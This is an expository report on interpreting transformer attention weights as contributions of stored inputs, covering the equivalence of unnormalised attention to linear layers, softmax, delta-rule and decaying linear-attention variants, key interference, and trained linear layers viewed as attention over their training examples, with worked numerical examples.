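# Interpreting transformer attention weights as contributions of stored inputs

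## Attention weights, stored inputs and the linear layer

An attention layer is a component of a neural network that combines stored vectors to produce its output. For each new input, the layer computes a number for each stored vector, called an attention weight, then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the products. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. This network design uses attention layers to carry information from one word to another. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call the transformer the de facto standard for processing sequences. OpenAI's GPT language models are transformers.

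An attention layer's output is a sum with one term for each stored vector, so an attention weight seems to measure how much one stored item contributed. Whether it does depends on how the layer computes its weights and on what "contributed" means. This interpretation is best supported in the special case where the weights are plain dot products, because the attention layer then computes exactly what a linear layer, the simplest building block of neural networks, would compute.

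### Vectors, matrices and a memory searched by similarity

A vector here is a list of numbers, such as (4, 1). A language model represents each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, as a vector. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (4, 1) = 1×4 + 2×1 = 6. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The dot product is only a rough measure of similarity because it also depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling one vector doubles the dot product without changing the vector's direction.

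A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, a grid of numbers that training has fixed:

$$y = Wx$$

Each entry of the output $y$ is the dot product of one row of $W$ with $x$. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. (Many linear layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which the equation omits.)

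One way to build such a matrix is the outer product of two vectors $v$ and $k$, written $v \otimes k$. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of $v$ times the $b$-th number of $k$. With $v$ = (3, 5) and $k$ = (1, 2), the rows of the matrix are (3, 6) and (5, 10). Applying it to (4, 1) gives (18, 30), which is 6 times (3, 5), and 6 is the dot product of (1, 2) and (4, 1). This holds in general:

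$$(v \otimes k)\,q = (k \cdot q)\,v$$

Multiplying the matrix by an incoming vector $q$ returns $v$ scaled by how well $q$ matches $k$, so the result is zero when $q$ is at right angles to $k$. In this sense, an outer product stores a pair of vectors, $k$ to match against and $v$ to return.

In attention, these three vectors are called the query, key and value, names that come from databases. *Learning to Unknot* (2020) describes ordinary retrieval as finding the key identical to the query and returning the value stored under it. Attention instead measures how similar each key is to the query and returns a mixture of all the values. The **query** is the vector that the layer compares with each **key**, and a **value** is a vector that the layer retrieves. A key and its value together make up a **stored input**. The **score** of a stored input is the dot product of its key with the query,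 and its **attention weight** is the number that multiplies its value in the sum. The score and the weight are the same number in the simplest kind of attention, but not in standard transformers.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare key-value memory to a book with an index. The index only helps a reader find a subject, and the text on the page explains it. A network likewise learns separately how to make keys and how to make values, so the keys can hold what is useful for finding an item and the values can hold what is useful for answering the query. The attention weights depend only on the query and the keys, so two stored inputs with the same key receive the same weight, however different their values are.

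### One attention head in full

The unit that does this work in a transformer is the attention head. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) define a head by three matrices, one each for queries, keys and values. Suppose the model has read $t$ tokens, with vectors $x_1$ to $x_t$, and is computing the head's output at the latest one. The head first makes its query from the latest token, and a key and a value from every token $j$ up to and including it:

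$$q = W_Q x_t \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are three linear layers, which the literature calls projections. The head then computes the scores, $s_j = k_j \cdot q$, and turns them into attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{t} \exp(s_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. **Softmax** takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so its results are positive and sum to one.

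Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is a practical measure to keep scores from growing with the length of the keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so for keys of 64 numbers a typical score has a magnitude of about 8. Softmax turns two scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At such extremes a small change in a score hardly changes the weights, so training, which works by small changes, gets almost no signal. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products performed poorly with long keys. Dividing by 8 changes the two scores to 1 and 0, and the weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

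The head finishes by adding up the values and passing the sum through a fourth matrix, the output projection:

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_j v_j \qquad y = W_O\, r$$

The sum stops at $t$ because a model that generates text must not use tokens it has not yet produced. When such a model processes a whole text at once, as in training, implementations usually set the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

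A layer normally runs several heads in parallel. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues (2017) had eight, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, working on token vectors of 512. The original design joins the eight results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can get the same result by cutting this matrix into eight blocks, giving each head its own block and adding up the heads' outputs. The output is then a sum with a separate term for each token's contribution through each head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head in this form, as a sum of terms $a_j W_O W_V x_j$. A token also has no single attention weight. The encoder of the 2017 model, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads, so every pair of tokens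 had 48 weights.

Some models add biases to the projections. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) writes these out in full. Because the attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the same constant vector to the sum whatever the weights are. Several newer models, including Llama and PaLM, have no such biases, and the formulas here omit them.

### The same head without softmax

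The lecture notes treat the scaling as optional and mention that theorists sometimes replace softmax with other weight functions. The most drastic replacement is none at all. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, define unnormalised attention as the sum in which the score itself multiplies the value:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{t} (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$$

| | Softmax attention | Unnormalised attention |
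|---|---|---|
| Weight on stored input $j$ | $\exp(s_j/\sqrt{d})$ divided by the sum of all such exponentials | $s_j$ |
| Possible weights | above 0, at most 1 | any number, including negative ones |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | any number |
| What fixes the weight | the query and all the keys | the query and key $j$ |

Every term in the unnormalised sum is an outer product applied to the query. Adding the outer products first gives a single matrix, which is a linear layer, and the separate keys and values can then be discarded. A softmax head cannot be reduced this way, so it has to keep every key and value, and its storage grows with the length of the text.

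Irie and Gershman credit softmax with letting attention sharply select a few items from a large memory. They report that the basic linear transformer, which is close to the unnormalised version but still divides by a sum, largely performs worse than the standard transformer in practice. So most transformers don't use the version of attention that is easiest to interpret.

### Tokens and training examples

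A stored input can come from two places. The first is the context, the text that the transformer is currently processing. Each token in the context supplies a key and a value, which last only as long as the text stays within the context window, the maximum length the model can handle.

Training examples are the other source. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network's matrices in small steps that lower its error. For a linear layer, the step due to one example is an outer product of two vectors, the input $x_i$ that the layer received and an error signal $e_i$, which is the change in the layer's output that would reduce the error, scaled by the step size. After $N$ examples the matrix is

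$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \otimes x_i$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. As Irie and colleagues point out, such a layer is unnormalised attention over its own training history, plus the fixed term $W_0 x$. The training inputs are the keys, the error signals are the values, and any new input is the query.

The entries of a matrix such as $W$ are also called weights, but they stay fixed after training, while an attention weight is computed anew for each query. In this report, "attention weight" always has the second meaning.

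With tokens, an interpreter can inspect the separate keys and values, but softmax converts the scores into weights. With training examples, the weights are the raw scores, so the equivalence with a linear layer is exact. However, the trained matrix holds only the total, and nobody can recover the individual key-value pairs from it without a record of the training run. A token's value is something the network has learned to extract from that token, whereas a training example's value is a correction.

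### Heatmaps of attention weights

Before the transformer existed, researchers already read attention weights as an account of what a model used. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, trained a network to translate English into French. For each French word, the network computed softmax weights over the positions of the English sentence, using scores from a small neural network instead of dot products. The researchers plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other and brighter cells for larger weights, and took the bright cells to mark the positions that were "considered more important". The bright cells fell where a bilingual reader would expect them, mostly along the diagonal but off it where French reverses the English order, as in "zone économique européenne" for "European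 Economic Area".

That is evidence that the weights follow the correspondence between words. It is weaker evidence about contribution, since the plots covered four sentences and were judged by whether they matched the reader's intuition. Each stored vector also summarised the whole English sentence, focusing on one word and those around it, rather than representing a single word.

The practice of reading attention weights as contributions spread nonetheless. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed plots in which several heads linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining medical models, says that the weights on words can "naturally" be read as the words' "contribution (or importance)". The textbook *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable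 AI* (2024) includes code for drawing a heatmap of the weights and presents it as a view of the model's focus. Softmax makes this reading easy to believe because its outputs are positive and sum to one, so they look like percentages. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the assumption that highly weighted inputs are responsible for the output, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) challenged that paper's tests. Irie and colleagues point out that a heatmap of attention weights leaves out the values, a limitation that also applies to their own plots of training examples.

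To judge whether attention weights can be read as contributions of stored inputs, we need to know when an attention layer is equivalent to a linear layer and when the weight on a stored input measures its contribution. The weight alone may not measure it, because the value it multiplies can be long or short and can point against the rest of the output. We also need to know what softmax changes, since nearly all published heatmaps show softmax weights.

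### A running example

The following example is small enough to work out by hand. It has three stored inputs and the query (2, 1), and it uses the given vectors directly, without projections or scaling.

| Stored input | Key | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 |

The first score is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, and the others are computed the same way. The third key is the sum of the first two, so its score is the sum of theirs, and the third stored input has the highest score. Its value has a negative first entry, while the value of stored input 1 has a positive one, so these entries partly cancel when a layer adds the two values with positive weights.

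## When unnormalised attention equals a linear layer

Unnormalised attention over the three stored inputs of the running example gives the same output as multiplying the query by one small matrix. The scores are 2, 1 and 3, so attention returns

$$2\,(2,0) + 1\,(0,2) + 3\,(-1,1) = (1,5)$$

The matrix is the sum of the three outer products:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

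With the query (2, 1), the first row of $W$ gives 1×2 − 1×1 = 1 and the second gives 1×2 + 3×1 = 5. $W$ doesn't depend on the query, so the same matrix works for every other query. For (1, 0), unnormalised attention and the linear layer both give (1, 1).

### The proof

Write $k_j^\top$ for a key laid out as a row. Then $k_j^\top q$ is the dot product of key and query, and $v_j k_j^\top$ is the outer product $v_j \otimes k_j$. The output of unnormalised attention is

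$$\begin{aligned} y &= \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j \\ &= \sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) \\ &= \sum_j (v_j k_j^\top)\, q \\ &= \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q = Wq \end{aligned}$$

The second line moves the score, a single number, to the other side of the value. The third line multiplies the value by the key before multiplying by the query, which is allowed because matrix multiplication is associative. The last line factors out the query, which all the terms share.

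Irie and colleagues call two systems equivalent when they give the same output for every input, even if they use different amounts of computing resources. An attention head whose keys and values have 64 numbers each needs 128 numbers for every stored input, while the equivalent linear layer's matrix has 4,096 entries regardless of how many inputs are stored. With more than 32 stored inputs, the matrix takes less memory.

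Under this identity, the output is a matrix times the query, and the weight on each value is the score of that value's own key, regardless of what else the layer has stored. Reading attention weights as contributions requires both properties, but several variants of linear attention have only the first.

### From the perceptron to linear transformers

Irie and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1964 paper by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer on the perceptron, an early trainable classifier. A perceptron outputs a single number, so its weight matrix has one row and its stored values are single numbers. One can compute the output from that row (the primal form) or from the stored examples and their dot products with the new input (the **dual form**). For a layer with many outputs, multiplying the input by $W$ is the primal form and unnormalised attention is the dual form.

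Research on memory arrived at the same formula. Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972, which Gershman and colleagues restate in terms of keys and values, starts as a matrix of zeros and adds one outer product for each stored item. Such models were given the patterns to associate, whereas Schmidhuber's fast weight networks of the early 1990s learned to produce them. One network, whose weights change only during training, produces keys and values, and their outer products change the weights of a second network while it processes a sequence. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, write the 1991 design with an activation function that acts on the whole matrix after each addition. This design matches unnormalised attention exactly only if the function leaves the matrix unchanged. With any other function, the output is still a matrix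 times the query, but the matrix is no longer a sum with one term per stored input.

*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) added a fast weight matrix to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal vector along. The matrix is built from the network's past internal vectors, each of which serves as both key and value. The paper showed that multiplying the current vector by this matrix gives exactly the same result as attending to the past vectors, with each weighted by its dot product with the current vector and by a factor for its age. The simulations used the attention form because the sequences were shorter than the vectors, and because the matrix form would have needed a separate matrix for each sequence, which rules out training on batches. In one test, the network read a string of letter-digit pairs and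 then had to give the digit paired with one of the letters. With 20 internal units, the fast weight network had an error rate of 1.81%, compared with 60.81% for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, but with 100 units both made almost no errors.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from attention and derived the matrix form. The computation needed for softmax attention grows with the square of the text's length, but in the matrix form it grows in proportion to the length. They reported generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. Schlag and colleagues then pointed out that these linear transformers are the fast weight networks of the 1990s with a normalising division added. Irie and colleagues (2022) stated the identity for any matrix that is a sum of outer products, which let them apply it to layers whose key-value pairs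 come from gradient descent.

### Scores that a matrix can reproduce

The equivalence also holds when the weight is the dot product of $\varphi(k_j)$ and $\varphi(q)$, where the **feature map** $\varphi$ is a fixed function that turns each key or query into a finite list of numbers. The proof is the same with $\varphi(k_j)$ and $\varphi(q)$ in place of $k_j$ and $q$, and the matrix has one column for each number in the list.

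Squared scores are a case in point. For vectors of two numbers, the map

$$\varphi(a, b) = (a^2,\; b^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,ab)$$

turns the dot product into its square. In the running example the weights become 4, 1 and 9, and attention returns 4(2, 0) + 1(0, 2) + 9(−1, 1) = (−1, 11). The matrix now has rows (1, −1, −√2) and (1, 3, √2), the query becomes (4, 1, 2√2), and their product is also (−1, 11). The layer is linear in $\varphi(q)$ but not in $q$, since doubling the query quadruples the output.

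Larger feature maps need more computation. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculate that for squared scores the matrix form saves computation only when the sequence is longer than the square of the key dimension, which is 4,096 tokens for keys of 64 numbers. The exponential in softmax would need infinitely many features, so no finite matrix reproduces it exactly.

With most other functions of the score, the layer also can't be written as a single matrix. Gershman and colleagues call the function a memory applies to its scores the "separation operator", and in the plain linear case it leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose the layer instead replaces negative scores with zero, as in ReLU attention. The weights are still unnormalised, because nothing divides them by their sum. For the query (2, 1), all three scores are positive and the output is (1, 5), as before. For (−2, −1), all three are negative,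 so the output is (0, 0). A linear layer that returns (1, 5) for (2, 1) must return (−1, −5) for (−2, −1).

ReLU attention is linear only within a region of queries for which the same scores are positive. For the query (1, −2), the scores are 1, −2 and −1, so only stored input 1 contributes and the output is (2, 0), whereas the full matrix would give (3, −5). When keys have two or more dimensions, no finite feature map can make ReLU attention linear across all queries. Each key direction puts the bend between zero and positive weights in a different place, and a finite set of features cannot produce infinitely many independent bends. Applying ReLU to the keys and queries separately, before the dot product, keeps attention linear in the transformed query, because ReLU then acts as a feature map.

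### Stored inputs that depend on the query

The proof factors the query out of a sum over a fixed set of pairs. If the query also determines which pairs enter the sum, no single matrix gives the output for every query. For example, a layer that keeps only the highest-scoring stored input returns 3(−1, 1) = (−3, 3) for the query (2, 1) and 1(2, 0) = (2, 0) for the query (1, −2). If the layer were linear, it would return the sum of these outputs, (−1, 3), for the sum of the queries, (3, −1). But it selects stored input 1, whose score is 3, and returns 3(2, 0) = (6, 0).

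Ordinary self-attention has a milder version of the problem, because the latest token supplies both the query and one of the stored inputs. Without softmax, the output at token $t$ is

$$y_t = W_{t-1}\,q_t + (k_t \cdot q_t)\,v_t$$

where $W_{t-1}$ holds the earlier tokens. The vectors $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are all linear in the token vector $x_t$, so doubling $x_t$ doubles the first part and multiplies the second by eight. The head is a linear layer with respect to its query, given the stored inputs. It is not a linear layer with respect to the token.

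Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-order Linear Attention*, propose a design in which the weights themselves depend on the rest of the memory. Leaving aside the causal mask, the weight on value $j$ is

$$\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

where $q_j$ is the query that token $j$ made when it was the latest. The output is still a matrix times the current query, and the layer can still update its memory token by token. But each weight is a sum over all the stored keys, so removing one token changes the weights on the others.

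### The causal mask and token positions

A model that generates text uses only the tokens up to the current one, so each position has a matrix of its own. The matrix at position $t$ is the previous matrix plus one outer product:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes k_t$$

If the stored inputs of the running example are successive tokens, the rows of the matrix are (2, 0) and (0, 0) after the first token, (2, 0) and (0, 2) after the second, and (1, −1) and (1, 3) after the third. Each token changes the matrix by one outer product, so a head that reads a thousand tokens is equivalent to a thousand linear layers. Without the mask, one matrix would serve all positions. Training software combines the two forms, as Irie and Gershman describe. It splits the text into chunks, uses the attention form within each chunk and carries a matrix from each chunk to the next.

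Rotary position encoding, which is common in current language models, rotates each key and query by an angle that grows with its position. The score is then the dot product of two rotated vectors, so the identity still holds. With an exaggerated rotation of 90° per position, the three stored inputs at positions 1 to 3, and the query at position 3, the keys become (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, −1), and the query becomes (1, −2). The scores are −2, 2 and 3. The last is still 3 because that key and the query rotate by the same angle. The attention output is (−7, 7). The matrix built from the rotated keys has rows (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and applying it to the rotated query also gives (−7, 7).

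Other models add a number $b_{t-j}$ to each score, which depends only on the distance between the two tokens. This splits the output in two:

$$y_t = W_t\,q_t + \sum_{j \le t} b_{t-j}\, v_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on the query. It acts like the bias of a linear layer, except that it changes from one position to the next. With biases of −2, −1 and 0 for the three stored inputs, this part equals (−4, −2), and the output moves from (1, 5) to (−3, 3). The weights become 0, 0 and 3. A stored input whose key is at right angles to the query can therefore have a weight well away from zero because of its position alone.

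### Later inputs that change earlier weights

Adding outer products never removes anything. If a layer stores one value under a key and later stores another value under the same key, a query for that key returns the sum of both. Schlag and colleagues replaced the plain addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key, then stores only the difference:

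$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t) \otimes k_t$$

The model computes the write strength $\beta_t$ from the current token. If the key has length one, the updated matrix returns $\beta_t$ times the new value plus $1 - \beta_t$ times the old value for that key. The new value therefore replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$.

To find the weight on each stored value, collect the terms that contain the old matrix:

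$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Each new token multiplies everything stored so far by a factor made from its own key. Starting from a matrix of zeros and applying the rule repeatedly gives the weight on value $j$ for a query $q$:

$$a_j = \beta_j\, k_j^\top (I - \beta_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}^\top) \cdots (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q$$

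The factors act on the query from right to left. The query first loses some or all of its component along the latest key, then along the key before that, and so on back to token $j+1$. The dot product with key $j$ uses only what is left. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that a factor removes the whole component only when the strength $\beta$ is one divided by the squared length of the key. Smaller strengths leave part of it. Irie and Gershman report that newer versions usually let the strength go up to 2. For a key of length one, a strength above 1 reverses the component's sign.

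Full replacement in the running example uses write strengths of 1, 1 and ½, the last because the third key has squared length 2. After the third write, the matrix has rows (0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). It returns (−1, 1) for the third key, which is the value stored there, and (−0.5, 0.5) for the query (2, 1). The product formula gives weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 for this query. Without the third stored input, the first two weights would be 2 and 1. The third key therefore makes the weight of stored input 2 negative, even though that input's score is still 1.

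One can also keep the plain scores as weights and change the values. The delta rule also adds outer products, each pairing a key $j$ with a correction to what the matrix already returned for that key. In the example the corrections are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1.5, −0.5), and weighting them by the plain scores 2, 1 and 3 again gives (−0.5, 0.5). An interpreter can therefore use either the original values, with weights that depend on later keys, or the corrections, which depend on earlier inputs, with the plain scores as weights. Both descriptions are exact, so the arithmetic alone does not determine how much stored input 2 contributed.

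Many recent linear-attention models also decay the matrix. Ba and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.95 at each step, so a vector stored 20 steps earlier keeps 36% of its original weight. Irie and Gershman list the update rules of about ten models, and the same repeated substitution gives the weights. The table omits feature maps, and $P$ is the product of delta-rule factors from token $j+1$ to token $t$.

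| Model | Matrix after token $t$ | Weight on value $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | $W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes k_t$ | $k_j \cdot q$ |
| RetNet | $\lambda W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes k_t$ | $\lambda^{t-j}\,(k_j \cdot q)$ |
| Mamba2 | $\lambda_t W_{t-1} + v_t \otimes k_t$ | $\lambda_{j+1} \cdots \lambda_t\,(k_j \cdot q)$ |
| DeltaNet | $W_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t) \otimes k_t$ | $\beta_j\, k_j^\top P\, q$ |
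| Gated DeltaNet | $\lambda_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \lambda_t W_{t-1}k_t) \otimes k_t$ | $\lambda_{j+1} \cdots \lambda_t\, \beta_j\, k_j^\top P\, q$ |

RetNet's fading depends only on age, so two equally old tokens keep the ratio of their scores. Mamba2 computes $\lambda_t$ from the current token, and a single $\lambda_t$ near zero can wipe out everything before it. Unlike the delta rule, neither kind of fading changes the sign of a weight or depends on how similar two keys are. Gated Linear Attention computes a separate rate for each row of its matrix. If the rows correspond to entries of the key, each product in the dot product fades at its own rate. If they correspond to entries of the value, a token's weight is no longer a single number.

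Zhang, Ta and colleagues also change how keys and values are paired. Their layer stores each token's value under the previous token's key, on the grounds that this key was what the model had available when it predicted the new token. Each stored input therefore comes from two tokens, so a heatmap with one column per token would need a rule for assigning the input to a column.

These rules are popular because they work better than plain addition. Schlag and colleagues trained models on sequences of 40 key-value pairs in which 20 keys kept receiving new values, then asked for the latest value of one key. Models using the delta rule learned this task, while those using plain addition failed. Training with the delta rule was slow on long texts until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced a parallel algorithm. Moderately sized language models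 trained this way compared well with other recent linear designs. Irie and Gershman report that Gated DeltaNet has beaten DeltaNet at language modelling, but that fading made results worse in some game-playing tasks. They have not published the game-playing result separately.

### Capacity and interference

A layer in attention form can store keys and values without limit, but the extra storage helps only if the layer can retrieve single items from it. Without softmax or some other nonlinear retrieval, the layer can do only what a fixed-size matrix can, and Irie and Gershman call its growing memory "merely as powerful" as the fixed one.

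What goes wrong is visible when the query is itself a stored key. For a key $k_i$ of length one,

$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

When queried with $k_i$, the layer returns the value stored with $k_i$ plus a multiple of every other value whose key is not orthogonal to $k_i$. In the running example, querying with the first key returns (1, 1) instead of the stored value (2, 0), because the third key overlaps with the first and its value contributes (−1, 1).

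At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, so with more than $d$ stored inputs, some $d$-dimensional keys must overlap. The effect on the output depends on the keys. If 64-dimensional keys of length one point in random directions, the dot product of two keys typically has a magnitude of about ⅛. With 64 other stored inputs, and unrelated values of equal length, the unwanted part of the output is about as long as the wanted value.

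A better writing rule can remove some of this interference. Plain addition needs perpendicular keys for perfect recall, but for up to $d$ linearly independent keys, there is a matrix that returns any values we choose. Ba and colleagues similarly note that in older memory networks, repeated error correction uses the weights much more efficiently than a single outer product per item. But no rule can store all three pairs of the running example. The third key is the sum of the first two, so any linear layer that returns the correct values for those two must return (2, 2) for the third, instead of the stored value (−1, 1).

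Schlag and colleagues measured the limit with keys of 64 numbers. They trained models to store between 20 and 600 pairs, each with a different key, and then return the value for one of them. Linear attention with 64 features began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Three versions of a feature map that spreads the keys over 128, 256 and 384 features began to fail when the number of pairs was close to the number of features. Softmax attention did better than all of them, though it had trouble converging fully beyond 500 pairs. Because the models learned their own keys, these limits are close to the best achievable through training, and they roughly match the number of perpendicular directions available.

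Language models can far exceed this limit. In a small model that the same researchers trained on Wikipedia articles, each head had keys of 16 numbers for a context of 256 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 38.3 with plain addition, 35.5 with the delta rule and 34.1 with softmax, so the delta rule closed two thirds of the gap between plain addition and softmax. When a larger model carried its matrix through whole articles, perplexity was above 260 with plain addition and 29.4 with the delta rule. Interference probably explains part of plain addition's failure, but that model also divided by a running sum that kept growing, and removing this division made the results even worse.

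Even with interference, the attention weights are exactly the factors by which the layer multiplied the stored values before adding them up. But in an overloaded layer, many of the weights come from accidental overlap between keys, so a large weight is poor evidence that the query was meant to retrieve the corresponding token.

### Many stored sets, one matrix

Different sets of stored inputs can produce the same matrix, so the matrix alone doesn't determine which inputs were stored. The matrix of the running example, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 3), also results from storing key (1, 0) with value (1, 1) and key (0, 1) with value (−1, 3). Storing key (1, −1) with value (1, 0) and key (1, 3) with value (0, 1) produces it too. All three sets give the same output for every query, but their attention weights can differ. For the query (2, 1), the weights are 2, 1 and 3 in the original set, 2 and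 1 in the second, and 1 and 5 in the third.

A 64-by-64 matrix never needs more than 64 key-value pairs, however long the text behind it, so there is always a compact attention layer that behaves identically and whose keys match no real token. Even if the number of stored inputs is known, the matrix doesn't determine which pairs produced it. For example, doubling the third key to (2, 2) and halving its value to (−0.5, 0.5) leaves their outer product unchanged. The attention weight rises from 3 to 6, but this stored input still adds (−3, 3) to the output.

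A trained linear layer can be written as unnormalised attention in many ways, some with far fewer keys than there are training inputs. Irie and colleagues acknowledge this and use the form whose keys are the actual training inputs. Interpreting the layer this way requires a record of the training run, because those keys and their values can't be recovered from the weight matrix alone. The same problem seldom arises for the tokens of a context, because their separate keys and values can still be inspected.

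## A trained linear layer as attention over its training examples

The identity between linear layers and unnormalised attention covers any linear layer trained by gradient descent, because each training example adds one outer product to its matrix. That outer product comes from the chain rule. Suppose the layer receives a training input $x$ and outputs $y = Wx$, and the loss $L$ measures the network's error on this example. Entry $a$ of the output is $\sum_b W_{ab}x_b$, so a small change in $W_{ab}$ changes $y_a$ by $x_b$ times as much:

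$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ab}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_a}\,x_b$$

The whole gradient is then $g \otimes x$, where $g$ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Gradient descent subtracts this matrix times the learning rate $\eta$. With the error signal $e = -\eta g$, each step adds $e \otimes x$, and after $N$ examples the layer's output for a new input $q$ is

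$$y = W_0\,q + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot q)\, e_i$$

This is the dual form that Irie and colleagues study. It is exact for every linear layer in a deep network, because the other layers affect that layer's weights only through $x_i$ and $e_i$. But it doesn't turn the whole network into one sum over training examples, because there are nonlinear functions between the layers.

If training passes over the data six times, the layer stores each example six times, with a different error signal each time. Above the first layer, the keys also differ because training changes the layers below. If a new input $q$ is orthogonal to every training input, all the attention weights are zero and the layer returns $W_0 q$, the same output it would have given for $q$ before training.

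*Nested Learning* (2025) describes a trained linear layer as a memory that maps each data sample to its prediction error. An example that the network already handled well has an error signal near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the output, however closely its key matches the query.

### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Irie and colleagues state the dual form for plain gradient descent, but most networks are trained with more elaborate optimisers. The formulas below are derived from the optimisers' update rules, assuming one example per step and a constant learning rate.

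Momentum keeps a running total of past updates, shrinks it by a factor $\mu$ at each step, and adds the total to the matrix. Example $i$ therefore enters the matrix again at every later step, a little smaller each time. Weight decay multiplies the whole matrix by $1-\gamma$ before each update, so everything stored earlier fades. Repeated substitution gives the factor by which each optimiser multiplies the outer product $e_i \otimes x_i$ after $N$ steps:

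| Optimiser | Factor on example $i$ |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1 |
| With momentum | $(1-\mu^{N-i+1})/(1-\mu)$ |
| With weight decay | $(1-\gamma)^{N-i}$ |

With $\mu = 0.9$, the newest example has a weight of 1, and one from 50 steps earlier has a weight of almost 10. With $\gamma = 0.001$, an example from 1,000 steps earlier keeps 37% of its size, and the initial matrix $W_0$ shrinks in the same way. The update rule is the same as RetNet's, with training steps in place of tokens. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two factors for layers that keep every training example as a separate key-value pair. It suggests deleting old pairs once weight decay has made them negligible.

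Both changes preserve the outer products, so each example still has a single attention weight, equal to its score times the factor. The optimiser Adam does not preserve them, because it adjusts the step size separately for each entry of the matrix, dividing each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. For example, the outer product of (3, 5) and (1, 2) has rows (3, 6) and (5, 10). If Adam halves only the upper right entry, the rows become (3, 3) and (5, 10), and the matrix is no longer an outer product. Applying it to the query (4, 1) gives (15, 30), which is 5 times the first entry of (3, 5) and 6 times the second, so the example now has a different weight for each entry of its value.

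Adam's divisors also depend on the squared gradients of other examples. A complete training record still lets one split the trained matrix into one part per example, but the parts are no longer key-value pairs, and their sizes depend on what else was in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to derive Adam for their layers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, as the de facto standard for modern models in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. The exact reading of a trained layer as attention over examples therefore does not cover most current language models.

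### Weights on training images

Irie and colleagues tested this interpretation on networks small enough for them to record all the training inputs. They used plain gradient descent to train a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and saved every input to its three linear layers. Training took 3,000 steps of 128 images, which gives 384,000 stored inputs per layer, and the network classified 97% of the test images correctly. For each test image, they computed the dot product of each layer's input with each of the 384,000 inputs stored for that layer.

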